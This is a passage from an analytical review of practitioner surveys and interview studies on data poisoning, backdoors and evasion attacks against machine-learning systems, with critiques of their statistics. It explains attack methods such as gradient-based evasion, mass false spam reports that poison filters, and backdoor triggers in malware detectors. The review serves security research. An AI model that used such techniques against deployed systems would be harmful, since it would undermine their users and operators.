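Two participants misjudged their exposure in ways that Mink and colleagues could check against the attack literature. One, at a contractor whose models outsiders could query over the internet, thought adversarial examples were possible only if someone got "so deep inside backend that they can also modify our data". But an attacker can construct such inputs by querying a model from outside. The participant had also described something close to poisoning, the modification of stored data, under the name of a different attack. The other participant, at a bank, thought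 the security team would be the "first line of defense". But the bank's clients could query its models, and a dishonest client might extract private data that way without breaching anything the security team guards.

The gap most relevant to poisoning was between the people who collect data and those who train on it. A backdoor can enter during data collection and take effect only when the model is in use, so someone has to know the whole path from collection to use. Several data scientists did not know how their data had been gathered, and a data engineer did not know what others would do with the data. Some participants treated data as safe because it was internal. One participant said, "We just get it from [the client] and then we train." This participant could not estimate the chance of poisoning, which depended on what had happened at the client.

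Participants who did want a defence faced obstacles. Often no one had been given responsibility for it, and some participants passed it to the security team, the web developers or the owner of the company. One described the information security staff and the data scientists as living in "two different sets of worlds". Others had no time in their projects, or would have had to hire specialists they could not afford. Some defences also make models less accurate, and a participant who worked on government finance thought a bank would not accept that. Many said they would look for a ready-made tool in the software they already used, but none knew of one.

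Bieringer and colleagues had heard similar views from their 15 participants. Four said the problem was someone else's responsibility, and nine believed that something they already did would work as a defence. Seven doubted that attackers had the motive or the ability. "I'm not sure what the benefit is for whoever is trying to do that," said one who worked in medicine.

That doubt may be justified. Mink and colleagues treat the missing defences as a problem to be explained, citing attacks on real systems and arguing that many more may go unnoticed. But a small firm that forecasts sales from its own records may have little that an attacker would want and no outsider who could poison its data. Bieringer and colleagues acknowledge that their participants could be unconcerned because harmful attacks are still rare. Neither study can show whether participants as a group neglected the risk or judged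 it well, because the researchers did not inspect the companies' systems. They can only point to individual wrong answers, like the contractor's.

### Asking what the attacker gains

A survey can make a vote for poisoning less ambiguous by asking about each part of the threat separately. In *The Threat of Offensive AI to Organizations*, a study with 22 organizations, Mirsky, Demontis and colleagues (2021) gave 33 techniques separate scores for profit, achievability, harm and defeatability (how well defenders can prevent or detect the attack). They judged 24 of the techniques to be significant threats. They studied attackers who use AI against organizations, so this count does not show how poisoning ranks.

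The method would suit poisoning, though. A respondent could say that a poisoned fraud detector would do great harm and that the company would struggle to detect the attack, but that no outsider can reach the training data. A forced choice can't record that answer. The method would also make it easier to find out why two companies disagree, because they might differ only on how achievable the attack is.

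Nobody profits from a faulty sensor, so a respondent who had been thinking of one would have trouble answering the question about profit and might notice the mistake. Several of Bieringer's participants said that they could not imagine what an attacker would gain, which a single rating of relevance would not capture. Separate scores don't fully prevent misunderstandings, however. Someone who believes that poisoning requires breaking into the cloud will rate its achievability low, and the score will look like an informed estimate.

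### What interviews can and cannot settle

Interviews can uncover misunderstandings that questionnaires may miss. Mink and colleagues gave participants a definition and examples of attacks, but several still misunderstood who could carry them out or what would stop them, and only a detailed discussion cleared this up. Questionnaires usually describe an attack in a sentence or two and cannot check how respondents have read it. The wording of a question can also cause confusion. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) asked in its questionnaire whether respondents had encountered "a security issue related to Machine learning" during a project. The interviews suggest that some people would count a stolen password for the server that runs a model.

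The numbers from interviews are much weaker. Five of Bieringer's 15 participants (33%) did not bring up attacks on machine learning unprompted. Even if the 15 had been a random sample, the 95% Wilson interval would run from about 15% to 58%. Both teams stopped recruiting when they judged that further interviews were adding nothing new. This works for collecting the different ways people misunderstand poisoning, but it doesn't show how common each one is. Mink and colleagues deliberately did not calculate how often the researchers agreed when labelling the interviews, since they were not trying to measure prevalence, and they mostly write "several" or "a few" instead of giving counts.

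The participants were not a cross-section of the industry either. Bieringer and colleagues included no large companies, and freelancers on Upwork may differ from permanent staff. Boenisch and colleagues reached more people at large firms, but about 94% of those who opened their link did not finish, and those who did may have cared more about security than most. Their results therefore probably overstate awareness, yet 24% of respondents knew none of the attacks. Hiding the topic, as Mink and colleagues did, avoids this problem but brings in people whose work may give them little reason to think about attackers.

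Interviews can also change participants' opinions. After talking to Bieringer and colleagues, some participants said they had become more aware of attacks, and many asked about defences. A survey of them the next day might have found more concern about poisoning than the interviewers found at the start.

These studies give reasons to distrust a ranking but don't supply a better one. Grosse and colleagues, including three of the four researchers from the 2021 interview study, surveyed 139 practitioners to find out how common the views heard in those interviews were.

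## 2022: A questionnaire answered by 139 practitioners

Grosse and colleagues asked the same 139 people about attacks in four ways, and the importance of poisoning depended heavily on the question. Participants rated it highest when given a description and asked whether it was relevant to their work. Far fewer brought it up on their own, few expected any attack on their systems in the coming year, and only two described a case of poisoning they had experienced. The study appeared online in 2022 and in *IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security* in 2023.

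### Who answered

Before writing the questions, the researchers calculated that they needed between 67 and 97 participants to detect medium-sized effects. They first recruited from their own contacts and then advertised on social media, but more people responded to direct messages. So they joined online communities for people who work with machine learning and wrote to members individually. One of these communities was for users of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library for attacking and defending models. Its members probably knew more about poisoning than most practitioners.

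The researchers did not pay participants, because they did not want people to take part for the money. Unpaid volunteers are often already interested in the subject, and there was some sign of this here. Nine people looked at the questionnaire and declined because they felt they knew too little, had never come across the topic or thought it irrelevant to their field. They would probably have rated poisoning low or not at all, so the survey may overstate how relevant practitioners in general consider it.

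About two thirds of the participants were machine-learning engineers, machine-learning researchers or data scientists. Eighteen worked in healthcare and 15 in IT security. About a fifth worked for organizations with fewer than 50 employees and a third for ones with more than 500. Up to 35 were academics without industry experience, which may have lowered the number of attacks reported. Forty had taken a lecture or intensive course in adversarial machine learning.

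### Four measures from the same people

| Question | Answers about poisoning | Other answers |
|---|---|---|
| What are the most pressing security challenges? (open question) | 7 mentions | Evasion 3, model stealing 1, ordinary security 35, data 52 |
| Is this threat relevant in your work? (after a description) | Mean rating 2.37, the highest | Evasion 1.99, model stealing 1.71 |
| How high is the risk of an attack on your AI in the next 12 months? | Not asked separately | High or very high 17.2%, low or very low 49.6% |
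| Have you experienced a circumvention of your AI? (with a description of the worst) | 2 people | Evasion 3 people |

The questionnaire began with the open question, followed by the questions about experience and risk. Participants read descriptions of particular attacks only after answering these questions, so the descriptions could not influence their answers.

The welcome page partly defeated this precaution. *Why do so?* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), a short workshop version of the study, reproduces the page's text. The page gave "altered data to force wrong classification outputs" and "manipulated data to change trained models" as examples of what the researchers were looking for. These describe evasion and poisoning without naming them. Participants had read about both just before the open question, yet they mentioned poisoning only seven times and evasion only three times.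 Without the welcome page, there might have been even fewer mentions.

The two researchers who labeled the replies could give several labels to one reply, and they counted only the labels they agreed on. Poisoning accounted for seven of the roughly 150 labels they counted. Seven may be too low, because 17 people wrote something like "data security" without explaining the danger. Even if all 17 meant poisoning, the total would be 24, still below the 35 labels for ordinary security problems such as access control and flaws in software libraries.

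Participants who mentioned poisoning weren't always worried about it. One wrote that traditional attacks "still seem to be most prevalent" and that scenarios such as evasion and poisoning were less common.

The relevance ratings are less comparable with these answers than they look in the table. The open question let participants name anything, including stolen passwords and privacy law. For the ratings, participants considered only a few threats to machine learning, one at a time, and could not rate phishing or other ordinary attacks.

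### Six threats in a fixed order

For each threat, participants read a two-sentence description and chose between "very relevant", "relevant", "not very relevant" and "irrelevant". They could also answer that they did not know or did not understand the scenario. The researchers then asked them to explain their choice in an optional text box. Everyone saw the threats in the same order.

| Place | Threat | Mean rating | People who gave a reason | Of these, rated it relevant |
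|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Poisoning | 2.37 | 120 | 69 (58%) |
| 2 | Evasion | 1.99 | 103 | 54 (52%) |
| 3 | Backdoor | 1.76 | 92 | 43 (47%) |
| 4 | Made-up threat | 0.26 | Not published | Not published |
| 5 | Membership inference | 1.71 | 90 | 45 (50%) |
| 6 | Model stealing | 1.71 | 85 | 45 (53%) |

Apart from the made-up threat, the mean ratings never rise from one question to the next. Statistical tests in the paper's appendix show that the ratings for poisoning differ significantly from those for the other attacks, though only barely from evasion (p = 0.05), and show no significant differences among the other four. Grosse and colleagues left this result out of the main text because they attributed it to respondents' tiredness, though they gave real fear of poisoning as an alternative explanation.

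The number of participants who gave reasons fell steadily from 120 for poisoning to 85 for model stealing, which suggests that many were losing patience. Model stealing ranked second in the Microsoft survey, but this questionnaire asked about it last, and it tied for the lowest mean rating among the real attacks. Evasion received only two of the 29 picks in the Microsoft survey, but this questionnaire asked about it second, and it had the second-highest mean. This is only a hint that an attack's position affected its rating, because the two surveys asked different people different questions.

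However, the means fall less evenly than one would expect if tiredness were the only cause. They drop by 0.38 between the first and second place and by 0.23 between the second and third, but hardly at all after that. The largest drop came when participants had answered only one pair of questions about attacks. They may have taken more care over the first description, or used it as the standard for judging the rest. Either would favor poisoning even if no one was tired.

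Showing the attacks to each participant in a random order would have largely shown whether order affected the ranking. Each attack would have appeared about equally often in each position, so tiredness and extra care over the first description would have affected all of them alike. If poisoning had still ranked first, the reason would have been something about the attack or its description. The researchers could also have checked whether poisoning ranked lower when it appeared late.

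Even a simpler design, showing half of the participants the list in reverse, would have helped. About 70 people would then have seen poisoning first and about 70 would have seen it last. If position explained everything, poisoning's mean would have been about 2.4 in one half and 1.7 in the other. Given the spread of answers in this survey, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about 0.5 between groups of that size, so the researchers would probably have noticed the effect.

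Neither design would have shown what participants meant by their ratings. The description of poisoning refers to harming a model's performance, which is broader and more familiar than planting a pattern or copying a model through repeated queries. People might rate poisoning highly in any position because they know the problem of bad training data well.

### What the missing answers do to the means

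The means also include people who gave no rating. The appendix states that the researchers "encode replies without rating as well", but does not give the number they used. Participants rated risk in the next 12 months on a scale from 1 to 5, yet the results for that question also list a −1 category, which was almost certainly the code for a missing answer.

The relevance ratings probably contain a similar code. Participants from IT security companies gave poisoning an average of 3.0 with a standard deviation of 0.97, so some scores must have been above 3. The four steps therefore presumably ran from 1 for "irrelevant" to 4 for "very relevant". But the made-up threat averaged 0.26, so its average must include scores below 1.

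If each missing rating counts as −1, then

reported mean = (1 − m) · r − m

where r is the mean among people who gave a rating and m is the share who gave none. Suppose that the people who rated poisoning and the people who rated model stealing both gave an average of 2.6. If 6% of participants had not rated poisoning, its reported mean would be 2.38. If 25% had not rated model stealing, its mean would be 1.70. The published means are 2.37 and 1.71, so poisoning's whole lead over model stealing could come from missing answers.

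The spread of the answers fits this explanation. Scores of −1 lie far from the real ratings, so a threat with more missing answers should have a larger standard deviation. The published standard deviation is 1.36 for poisoning and 1.79 for model stealing. If the real ratings had a standard deviation of 1.05 for both attacks, the hypothetical missing shares of 6% and 25% would produce 1.33 and 1.80. The 19-percentage-point increase in missing ratings is also plausible, given that the share of participants who gave no reason rose from 14% to 39%.

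The published data don't prove that this happened. If the researchers used −2 for missing ratings, the same kind of calculation leaves poisoning ahead of the other attacks by about 0.2. The counts of people who gave reasons don't depend on how missing ratings were coded, but they leave out everyone who wrote nothing. Of the people who gave a reason, 58% had rated poisoning relevant, compared with 53% for model stealing. With so few participants, this gap could easily be due to chance. Poisoning may well have come first, but probably by much less than the means suggest.

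Answers may be missing for reasons other than tiredness. The description of model stealing begins with "Given an API / black box access to a model", which means that the attacker can send a model inputs and see its outputs but cannot look inside it. Some participants may not have understood this. Ticking "I don't understand" lowered the attack's mean more than judging it irrelevant did, although the two answers mean different things.

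### The threat that did not exist

The fourth threat was a check on careless answers. It was described as "Altering training data to delete an untrained model", with an explanation that a pattern in the data would delete the model after training. The description contradicts itself about whether the model has been trained, and training data does not delete models. Participants who read it should call the threat irrelevant or say that it makes no sense, so a "relevant" answer suggests that someone is ticking "relevant" for everything without reading.

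The made-up threat scored far below every real attack, with a less than one in a billion probability of such a difference arising by chance. This shows that the participants as a group were reading the descriptions. The mean of 0.26 does not show how many failed the check, because it combines people who rated the threat as irrelevant with people who gave no rating. Both responses were sensible, but the second lowered the mean more. The researchers do not report how many participants expressed high concern about the made-up threat, and they do not appear to have removed those participants' other answers.

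The check also helps show whether participants got tired. It came after three attacks, when they had already answered up to six questions about them, and most still noticed that something was wrong. Membership inference, which came next, had nearly the same mean as the backdoor attack before it. So participants had probably not started ticking boxes at random. Any tired participants more likely left answers blank, which the researchers counted as low scores.

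Passing the check is weaker evidence that people understood the real attacks, because noticing a contradiction takes much less knowledge than telling evasion from poisoning. Five people who called evasion irrelevant explained this by referring to training data, which evasion does not alter.

### Why poisoning seemed relevant, or not

Participants' written reasons are more useful than their ratings for judging how well they had thought about poisoning. Ten people considered it relevant because it fitted their particular use of machine learning, which was the most common reason. One of them used AI for security and considered tampered training data "one of the best ways for attackers to evade the system". Five thought a credible attacker existed, for example because many users contributed data. Four worried about bad decisions based on a faulty model, three about financial loss and three about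 bias.

Nine of the 69 people who explained why poisoning was relevant may have been thinking of accidents rather than attacks. The researchers labeled these replies "safety", a word they use for failures nobody caused on purpose. For evasion, replies with this label said the problem was relevant but not a security issue, and the label may mean the same for poisoning. Another nine people gave no argument for poisoning's relevance beyond something like "yes".

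Those who called poisoning irrelevant usually gave a concrete reason. Fourteen said outsiders could not reach their training data, and nine said the attack did not apply to their use of AI. One of the nine worked with data from clinical studies that their own organization ran. Eight doubted anyone would want to attack them. Five relied on people to check the data, and five relied on some other defence, such as using very little public data.

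A company can check who has access to its data more easily than it can judge the motives of an unknown attacker. But participants may have overestimated how closed their systems were. A company can keep strangers out of its database and still train on text they wrote, as happened with the spam filter. The survey had no question about where the data came from, so nobody can tell how many of the fourteen were right.

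Participants in IT security rated poisoning and backdoors equally, at 3.0 on average, while everyone else rated poisoning at 2.3 (p = 0.06) and backdoors at 1.6 (p = 0.002). Those in IT security had more reason to worry, since many of them presumably work with files or messages from strangers. A backdoor in a malware detector could let through any malicious file that contains the trigger, which gives criminals a clear motive. Participants outside IT security often could not see a motive. Asked about the chance to get a certain prediction out of the company's products, one who considered backdoors irrelevant wrote, "I can't see how it would benefit an attacker or user."

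### Expectation and experience

About 24 participants rated the risk of an attack on their AI in the next year as high or very high. Sixty-nine explained why poisoning was relevant, so at least about 45 of them did not give a high rating to the risk of an attack of any kind. These answers are compatible, since a threat can matter to someone's work without being likely in the next 12 months.

The order of the questions may explain part of the gap, because participants estimated the risk before they had read about the attacks, and some might have given a higher estimate afterwards. Even so, participants who expected an attack rated poisoning and evasion as more relevant than other participants did (p = 0.002 and p = 0.003).

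Twenty-four participants said that someone or something had circumvented their AI systems, but their ratings did not differ detectably from those of the other participants. One reason may be that most of the incidents they described had little to do with machine learning. The researchers found three cases of evasion and two of poisoning in the descriptions. Six people described data breaches, and four described ordinary attacks, such as criminals using the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency. The other nine gave no usable details.

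One of the two poisoning reports mentioned only systems "being retrained to provide false outputs". In the other, employees of a partner company who labeled training data felt threatened by automation and either delayed the work or sabotaged it. Deliberately wrong labels are poisoning in the strict sense, though delays are not. The fourteen participants who felt safe because outsiders had no access might not have considered contractors like these, who had been given the data.

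Two out of 139 is 1.4%, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 0.4% to 5%. As with the Microsoft interviews, the interval assumes a random sample, which this was not. It also assumes the reports are accurate, although nobody checked them.

The true number could be higher because participants described only their most severe incident, and 17 of the 24 had experienced more than one. The nine replies without details may include cases of poisoning, and one person refused to take part for confidentiality reasons. Successful attacks may also have gone unnoticed.

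But it could also be lower. When explaining their ratings, three people said they had encountered poisoning, but at least two of their accounts did not describe malicious attacks. One participant wrote of "something kind of like a poisoning attack", in which a very common family of malware had distorted a model's training, and blamed a badly configured filter. Another had seen poisoning in a penetration test, in which a company lets specialists attack its own systems. Counting these accounts as incidents would raise the figure, though neither involved a malicious attacker.

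### Does training make people worry more?

The 40 participants who had taken a lecture or course in adversarial machine learning gave poisoning a mean rating of 2.88, compared with 2.17 for the other 99 (p = 0.01). Grosse and colleagues describe this as an effect of knowledge, but they only asked people which courses they had taken. Someone who had learned about the attacks from reading or at work would be counted as lacking knowledge.

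People who had taken a course also rated the other real attacks higher. They rated evasion at 2.65, against 1.73 for people without a course, and membership inference at 2.40 against 1.42. Poisoning showed the smallest gap of the five real attacks and, judging by the ratings, was the one that people without a course could most easily imagine. The two groups did not differ significantly on the made-up threat, so a course did not simply make people call everything relevant.

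Courses may raise concern because they show people what an attacker can do. If so, practitioners who have not studied the subject underestimate the risk, and a survey of better-informed people would give more accurate answers. Several participants in Bieringer's interviews said the conversation had made them more aware of attacks, which offers some support for this explanation.

It is also possible that concern leads people to take courses. A person whose company builds malware detectors has a reason both to study attacks and to rate them as relevant. The researchers compare this to a chicken-and-egg problem. Their survey cannot show which came first because they questioned each person only once. They would have needed to question the same people before and after a course, and ideally a similar group that did not take one.

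In a later survey of 271 practitioners, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*) detected no link between knowledge of AI security and the access that outsiders had to participants' data and models. If this was also true of the 139, more open systems do not explain why people who had taken a course rated attacks higher. Those people may still have had more to lose, or have been more worried to begin with.

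Missing answers could also explain some of the difference. People without a course were presumably more likely to say that they did not know or did not understand. If 11% of them gave poisoning no rating and the rest rated it 2.6 on average, their reported mean would be about 2.2, close to the published 2.17. Among people who gave a rating, the gap between the groups would then be about 0.3 instead of 0.7.

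The link also affects how far the overall result applies to other practitioners. If only 5% of practitioners had taken such a course, instead of the 29% in this sample, and the rest answered like the 99 who had not, the mean for poisoning would fall from 2.37 to about 2.21 and the mean for evasion from 1.99 to about 1.78. Recruiting in communities interested in attacks therefore probably raised the scores without changing which attack ranked first.

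### Twelve professionals in 2023

A much smaller survey also put poisoning first. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, published in 2026, reports on 12 professionals recruited in 2023 through posters at a conference for women in cybersecurity and a message on a board that connects Carnegie Mellon University students with alumni. Of the 24 people who got in touch, the researchers accepted the 12 who worked in machine learning or security. Each received $5 for a survey of about ten minutes.

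Eight of the 12 answered a question about attacks on neural networks. Five chose poisoning, two chose altering the input to get a wrong prediction, and one chose reverse engineering the model. The researchers present these answers as the participants' view of which attack best describes what someone could do to a neural network. But the printed question was which statements "could be true about any Neural Network". An attacker could attempt any of the four attacks on the list, so an expert might have ticked them all. The answers show which possibility participants preferred to select, but not how likely they thought it was.

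Five out of eight is 63%, with a 95% Wilson interval from about 31% to 86%. If each of the eight people had picked one of the four attacks at random, some attack would have received five or more votes about 11% of the time. Participants who had found vulnerabilities in their own projects reported problems with privacy, general information security, reverse engineering, embedded devices and the extraction of features from data, none of which was poisoning.

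The paper's figures do not support its further claim that participants with an education in security were more concerned about attacks on machine learning, which would support the result from the 139 practitioners. The table behind the claim sorts participants by how relevant they considered security to machine learning. One of the seven with an education in security chose "extremely relevant", compared with three of the five without, so the group with that education was, if anything, less concerned.

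The claim depends on a misuse of Fisher's exact test, a method for small tables of counts. The test's p-value is the sum of the probabilities of the observed table and all other tables that are at least as unlikely. The researchers reported only the probability of the observed table, 0.035, and took it as significant because it was below 0.05. The correct p-value is about 0.07, which is above that threshold.

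The paper reports 0.001 for education in privacy, its strongest result. The formula it prints gives 0.18 for the same table, so the reported value must be an arithmetic error. The correct p-value is about 0.73.

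## 2022–2024: Studies of how real attackers behave and what access they have

Practitioners can only guess which attacks criminals will try, so some researchers studied the attackers instead. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) compared attacks on commercial systems with those in research papers and concluded that real attackers mostly use simple tricks. When they presented the paper in February 2023, they traced it to a July 2022 seminar that had opened with Kathrin Grosse's talk on her team's survey of practitioners. The paper's evidence is about evasion, so it cannot show whether attackers poison training data.

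Grosse and her colleagues then asked 271 practitioners which parts of their systems outsiders could reach, and separately collected reports of past attacks.

### What computing a gradient means

Suppose a phishing detector scores screenshots of web pages and blocks pages with high scores. The gradient lists, for each pixel, how much the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. An attacker who has the gradient knows whether to brighten or darken each pixel to lower the score.

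Small changes in the right directions add up. Suppose a simple detector multiplies each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. The attacker changes every pixel by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, which a person would hardly notice. If every change follows the gradient, the score moves by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. If the attacker picks the directions at random, most changes cancel out and the score typically moves by about 0.01.

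Calculating the gradient exactly requires the model's internal parameters. An attacker without them can estimate it by sending the model many slightly different inputs, or train a copy of the model and use the copy's gradient. Both methods work best when the attacker can send many queries and see the answers.

### Four case studies, all on evasion

Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's defences against spam, a commercial phishing detector and two hacking competitions.

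Facebook uses four layers of checks. The first three look for signs that a script is posting, that an account is fake or stolen, and that its activity differs from a normal user's. In the fourth, classifiers examine the content, and most research papers study attacks on this layer. A blocked spammer cannot tell which layer was responsible, and the same post may get different responses at different times. Anyone trying to estimate a gradient with thousands of test posts would run into the automation check first. This case study explains why gradient methods would be difficult to use against Facebook, but it does not count attacks.

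The phishing detector provides the only data on real attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures, and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". They then obtained the logs of a security company whose detector combines several image classifiers, for example one that recognizes logos. In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and sent human analysts the 9,174 it was unsure about. Two of the researchers went through screenshots of these pages and stopped after 4,600, when they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples. The table shows what the attackers had done to those 100 pages.

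| What the attackers had done | Pages |
|---|---|
| Changed the style of the company name in the logo | 25 |
| Blurred the logo | 23 |
| Cropped the image | 20 |
| Left out the company name | 16 |
| Left out the logo | 13 |
| Used a different logo | 12 |
| Stretched the logo | 11 |
| Used several overlapping or repeated forms or images | 10 |
| Put a pattern in the background | 8 |
| Disguised words related to logging in, such as "Passwrd" | 6 |
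| Masked part of the page | 3 |

The counts add up to 147 because some pages combined several tricks. Phishers have used many of these tricks for decades to stop software from reading text in images, and none requires computing gradients. Apruzzese and colleagues have released the screenshots, so other researchers can check the classification.

The way Apruzzese and colleagues chose the pages limits what their counts can prove. If a gradient attack works well, the detector classifies the page as harmless with high confidence and does not send it to the analysts, so the sample leaves out the most successful attacks of any kind. They also picked the 100 pages by eye, and a person may see nothing unusual in a page whose pixels have changed only slightly. They acknowledge that they cannot rule out that attackers used gradients, because it is very hard to prove how someone made a page. But their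 conclusion is plausible for this detector, because attackers could see its verdict only by subscribing to the company's product and waiting for their page to appear on a blocklist, and blurring a logo takes almost no effort.

In the 2021 anti-phishing competition, contestants had to alter ten phishing pages so that they looked the same on screen but got past seven detectors. Four teams achieved all 70 evasions, with 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. Researchers often measure the effort of an attack by its number of queries. The winners, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, used the fewest, but they finished on the last of the 42 days. One person working alone finished in 12 days with 608 queries. If everyone worked throughout, the winners spent 84 person-days, seven times as many as the person working alone. Apruzzese and colleagues give the difference as eightfold.

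The winners considered training a copy of the detectors, which is one way to get a gradient, but decided against it because it would have taken too many queries. Apruzzese and colleagues suggest that the team might have gone ahead if the leaderboard had been hidden. The rules rewarded contestants for sending few queries, so the result is weaker evidence about criminals, who aren't scored that way.

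The 2020 malware competition had separate contests for defenders and attackers. The winning defence stopped 77% of the malicious files that attackers submitted. The winning attackers got all 50 of their files past every detector, mainly by hiding the malicious program inside another program.

All four case studies are about evasion. Apruzzese and colleagues explain that they studied threat detection systems and therefore focused on malicious inputs to trained models. They did not examine any training data for signs of tampering, and their reported database search did not include the word "poisoning". An attacker could have poisoned the phishing detector in July 2022 without leaving any trace in the 100 screenshots.

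The phishing detector gave attackers a possible way to poison its training data. The company improved the detector using analysts' verdicts on uncertain pages, which could include pages made by attackers. An attacker could deliberately make pages that confuse the detector, hoping it would learn the wrong thing from them. One of the papers that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed, published in 2021, is about attacks on systems that learn this way.

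### What researchers study instead

Apruzzese and colleagues also screened 1,549 papers from the four leading computer security conferences between 2019 and 2021, and reviewed the 88 on attacks against machine learning or defences against them. About half were on evasion and a fifth on poisoning. Sixty-three percent tested their methods on images, while 5% considered malware, phishing or network intrusion, where attackers are certainly active. Only 20% experimented on a machine-learning system in real use, and 27% did not mention costs.

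Their table of the 88 papers shows that poisoning research was even further from practice. Only one of the 18 papers mainly about poisoning attacked a system in real use, a code completion tool.

Poisoning papers also became more common, with four of 23 in 2019, three of 24 in 2020 and 11 of 41 in 2021. Apruzzese and colleagues suspect that the Microsoft interviews caused the increase by showing that industry was particularly worried about poisoning. The timing fits, but the numbers are small, and researchers may have moved on from the crowded field of evasion. If Apruzzese and colleagues are right, ten answers in those interviews influenced what researchers worked on, and the new papers then made the next group of survey respondents more likely to have heard of poisoning.

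The paper ends with four recommendations:

- Researchers should specify what an attacker knows and can do with every part of a system, including the steps before and after the model.
- They should estimate what an attack costs the attacker and what a defence costs the defender, including people's time.
- Companies and academics should work together, for example by giving researchers access to real systems.
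- Researchers should publish their code, and others should treat mistakes in it as something to learn from.

The advice on costs comes closest to explaining how companies prioritize threats. Apruzzese and colleagues quote the head of AI at Sophos, a security company, who asked in 2022 why he should prioritize adversarial examples when many more common attacks already got past detection. He thought the engineering around an attack was the expensive part, because attackers need a tool that produces many different files with no telltale pattern. A company that thinks this way will also rank poisoning low until it sees cases, however much damage a successful attack could do.

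The paper also recommends that researchers use "evasion" for the attacker's goal of getting past a detector, whatever the method. Its reasoning is that nobody wants to poison a dataset for its own sake, and a spammer who poisons a filter is trying to evade it. This makes sense from the attacker's point of view, but it would make poisoning harder to count, because a successful poisoning attack on a spam filter would appear under evasion if incident reports recorded only the goal.

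### Simple attackers can still poison

The paper's title makes it easy to confuse the claim that attackers use simple methods, which the phishing pages support, with the claim that they do not poison training data. The first claim does not imply the second, because poisoning, like evasion, can be simple or sophisticated.

| | Changes the input to a trained model | Changes the training data |
|---|---|---|
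| Without a gradient | Blurring the logo on a phishing page | Reporting thousands of spam messages as legitimate |
| With a gradient | Calculating a small change for every pixel | Calculating which training examples would damage the finished model most |

Apruzzese and colleagues found many examples of the top-left combination but no confirmed example of the bottom-left one. They did not look for either kind of attack in the right-hand column.

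Mass false labelling is the clearest case of crude poisoning. Many services let users mark messages as spam or "not spam" and use these reports as training labels. Suppose a spammer uses each of 1,000 accounts to mark 20 of their own messages as legitimate. If the service trusts those reports, its training data gains 20,000 wrong labels, and the spammer needs no knowledge of the model or of mathematics. Vassilev and colleagues list attempts on Gmail's spam filter, which would be evidence that some attackers do poison training data and that they use simple methods.

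Apruzzese and colleagues argue that attackers choose whatever gives them the most for the least effort. If blurring a logo on a phishing page is enough to evade detection, poisoning is wasted effort. But a phisher has to blur the logo on every new page, while a poisoned filter may let through every later message of the same kind. Poisoning becomes more attractive when the attacker sends large volumes and the service retrains often on user feedback. Many companies have no report button and train only on their own records, which makes them less attractive targets for poisoning.

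The defences in the Facebook case study would also hinder crude poisoning. Submitting twenty thousand false reports would require many accounts or a script, which the first two layers check for. The attacker could use fewer accounts and report more slowly, but then the wrong labels would make up a smaller share of the data. False reports at practical levels did little harm in the *SpamDam* experiment.

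### How much training data outsiders can reach

Attackers can only poison data that they can influence. Between April and July 2023, Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 people who worked with AI to find out how often attackers can do this. They presented the results at the 2024 USENIX Security Symposium. They recruited unpaid participants much as they had for the questionnaire to 139 practitioners. Most of the 43 questions were about the AI systems themselves. About a third of respondents worked for companies with fewer than 50 employees, and 28% for companies with more than 1,000. Seventy people answered only part of the questionnaire.

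Of the 271 respondents, 71.6% said that outsiders could not access their training data, and 6.6% said that they could. The remaining 22% or so presumably skipped the question. Excluding them, the share with accessible data is 18 of about 212, or 8.5%. If the sample were random, the 95% Wilson interval would be roughly 5% to 13%.

The question offered a third answer, that the data was under access control. Grosse and colleagues probably counted this answer as "not accessible", since the two published figures and the people who skipped the question seem to account for everyone. If so, the 71.6% includes companies whose own staff, clients or contractors can change the data, like the partner company's employees who sabotaged labels in the earlier survey, and the 6.6% measures exposure to strangers but not insiders.

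Training data that outsiders cannot access may still have come from public sources. Among the respondents with closed training data, 47.1% used nothing from public sources such as the internet, but about 42% took at least 1% of their training data from them, and 10% took more than three quarters. An attacker could alter this data before the company collects it. Some practitioners who told Grosse's team in the earlier survey that outsiders could not reach their data may have overlooked this possibility.

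The share of training data that is public is only an upper limit on how much an attacker can change. A company that takes half of its training data from official weather records faces little risk from strangers, who cannot edit those records, whereas anyone can write the product reviews that another company might collect. Grosse and colleagues did not ask a question that would separate these cases, and they note that nobody knows how carefully companies check public data before using it.

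Grosse and colleagues then compared the respondents' answers with published research, using a 2022 overview of poisoning attacks by Cinà, Grosse and colleagues. The table shows how much of the training data the attacker alters in those papers and how many respondents took that share of their data from public sources. Figures marked "up to" are estimates and overlap. 20.7% of respondents gave no answer.

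| Share of training data | Poisoning papers | Backdoor papers | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 30% | 3 | 0 | Up to 30.3% |
| 10–30% | 13 | 20 | Up to 10.7% |
| Less than 10% | 1 | 12 | 20.4% |
| None | 0 | 0 | 30.3% |

Most papers on poisoning and backdoors assume that the attacker can alter between 10% and 30% of the training data. This range fits the fewest respondents, because companies tend to use either a lot of public data or little to none. Grosse and colleagues conclude that research assumes attackers can alter too much data and should concentrate on attacks that alter less than 10%.

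Part of this mismatch comes from the questionnaire. Its answer options skipped from "10%–15%" to "25%–50%", so a company with 20% public data had no correct option. The gap lies in the middle of the range that most papers assume. Few respondents with closed data chose the neighbouring answers (4.1% and 5%), so the conclusion would probably hold with a complete list.

Companies may still be vulnerable even if researchers' usual assumptions rarely hold. Grosse and colleagues estimate that an attack requiring changes to 5% of the training data could apply to as many as 40.6% of the cases in their sample, assuming the attacker can alter all public data. The dictionary attack on the spam filter SpamBayes needed only 1%.

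The survey counted projects, so its percentages do not apply directly to organizations. Respondents who worked on several projects had to choose one, and the questionnaire suggested their favourite. If a company has ten independent projects, each with an 8.5% chance of having training data that strangers can access, the chance that at least one is exposed is 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or about 59%. Projects in one company probably resemble each other, which would make the true figure lower. But a large organization can easily have one exposed project even if exposure is rare for any single project.

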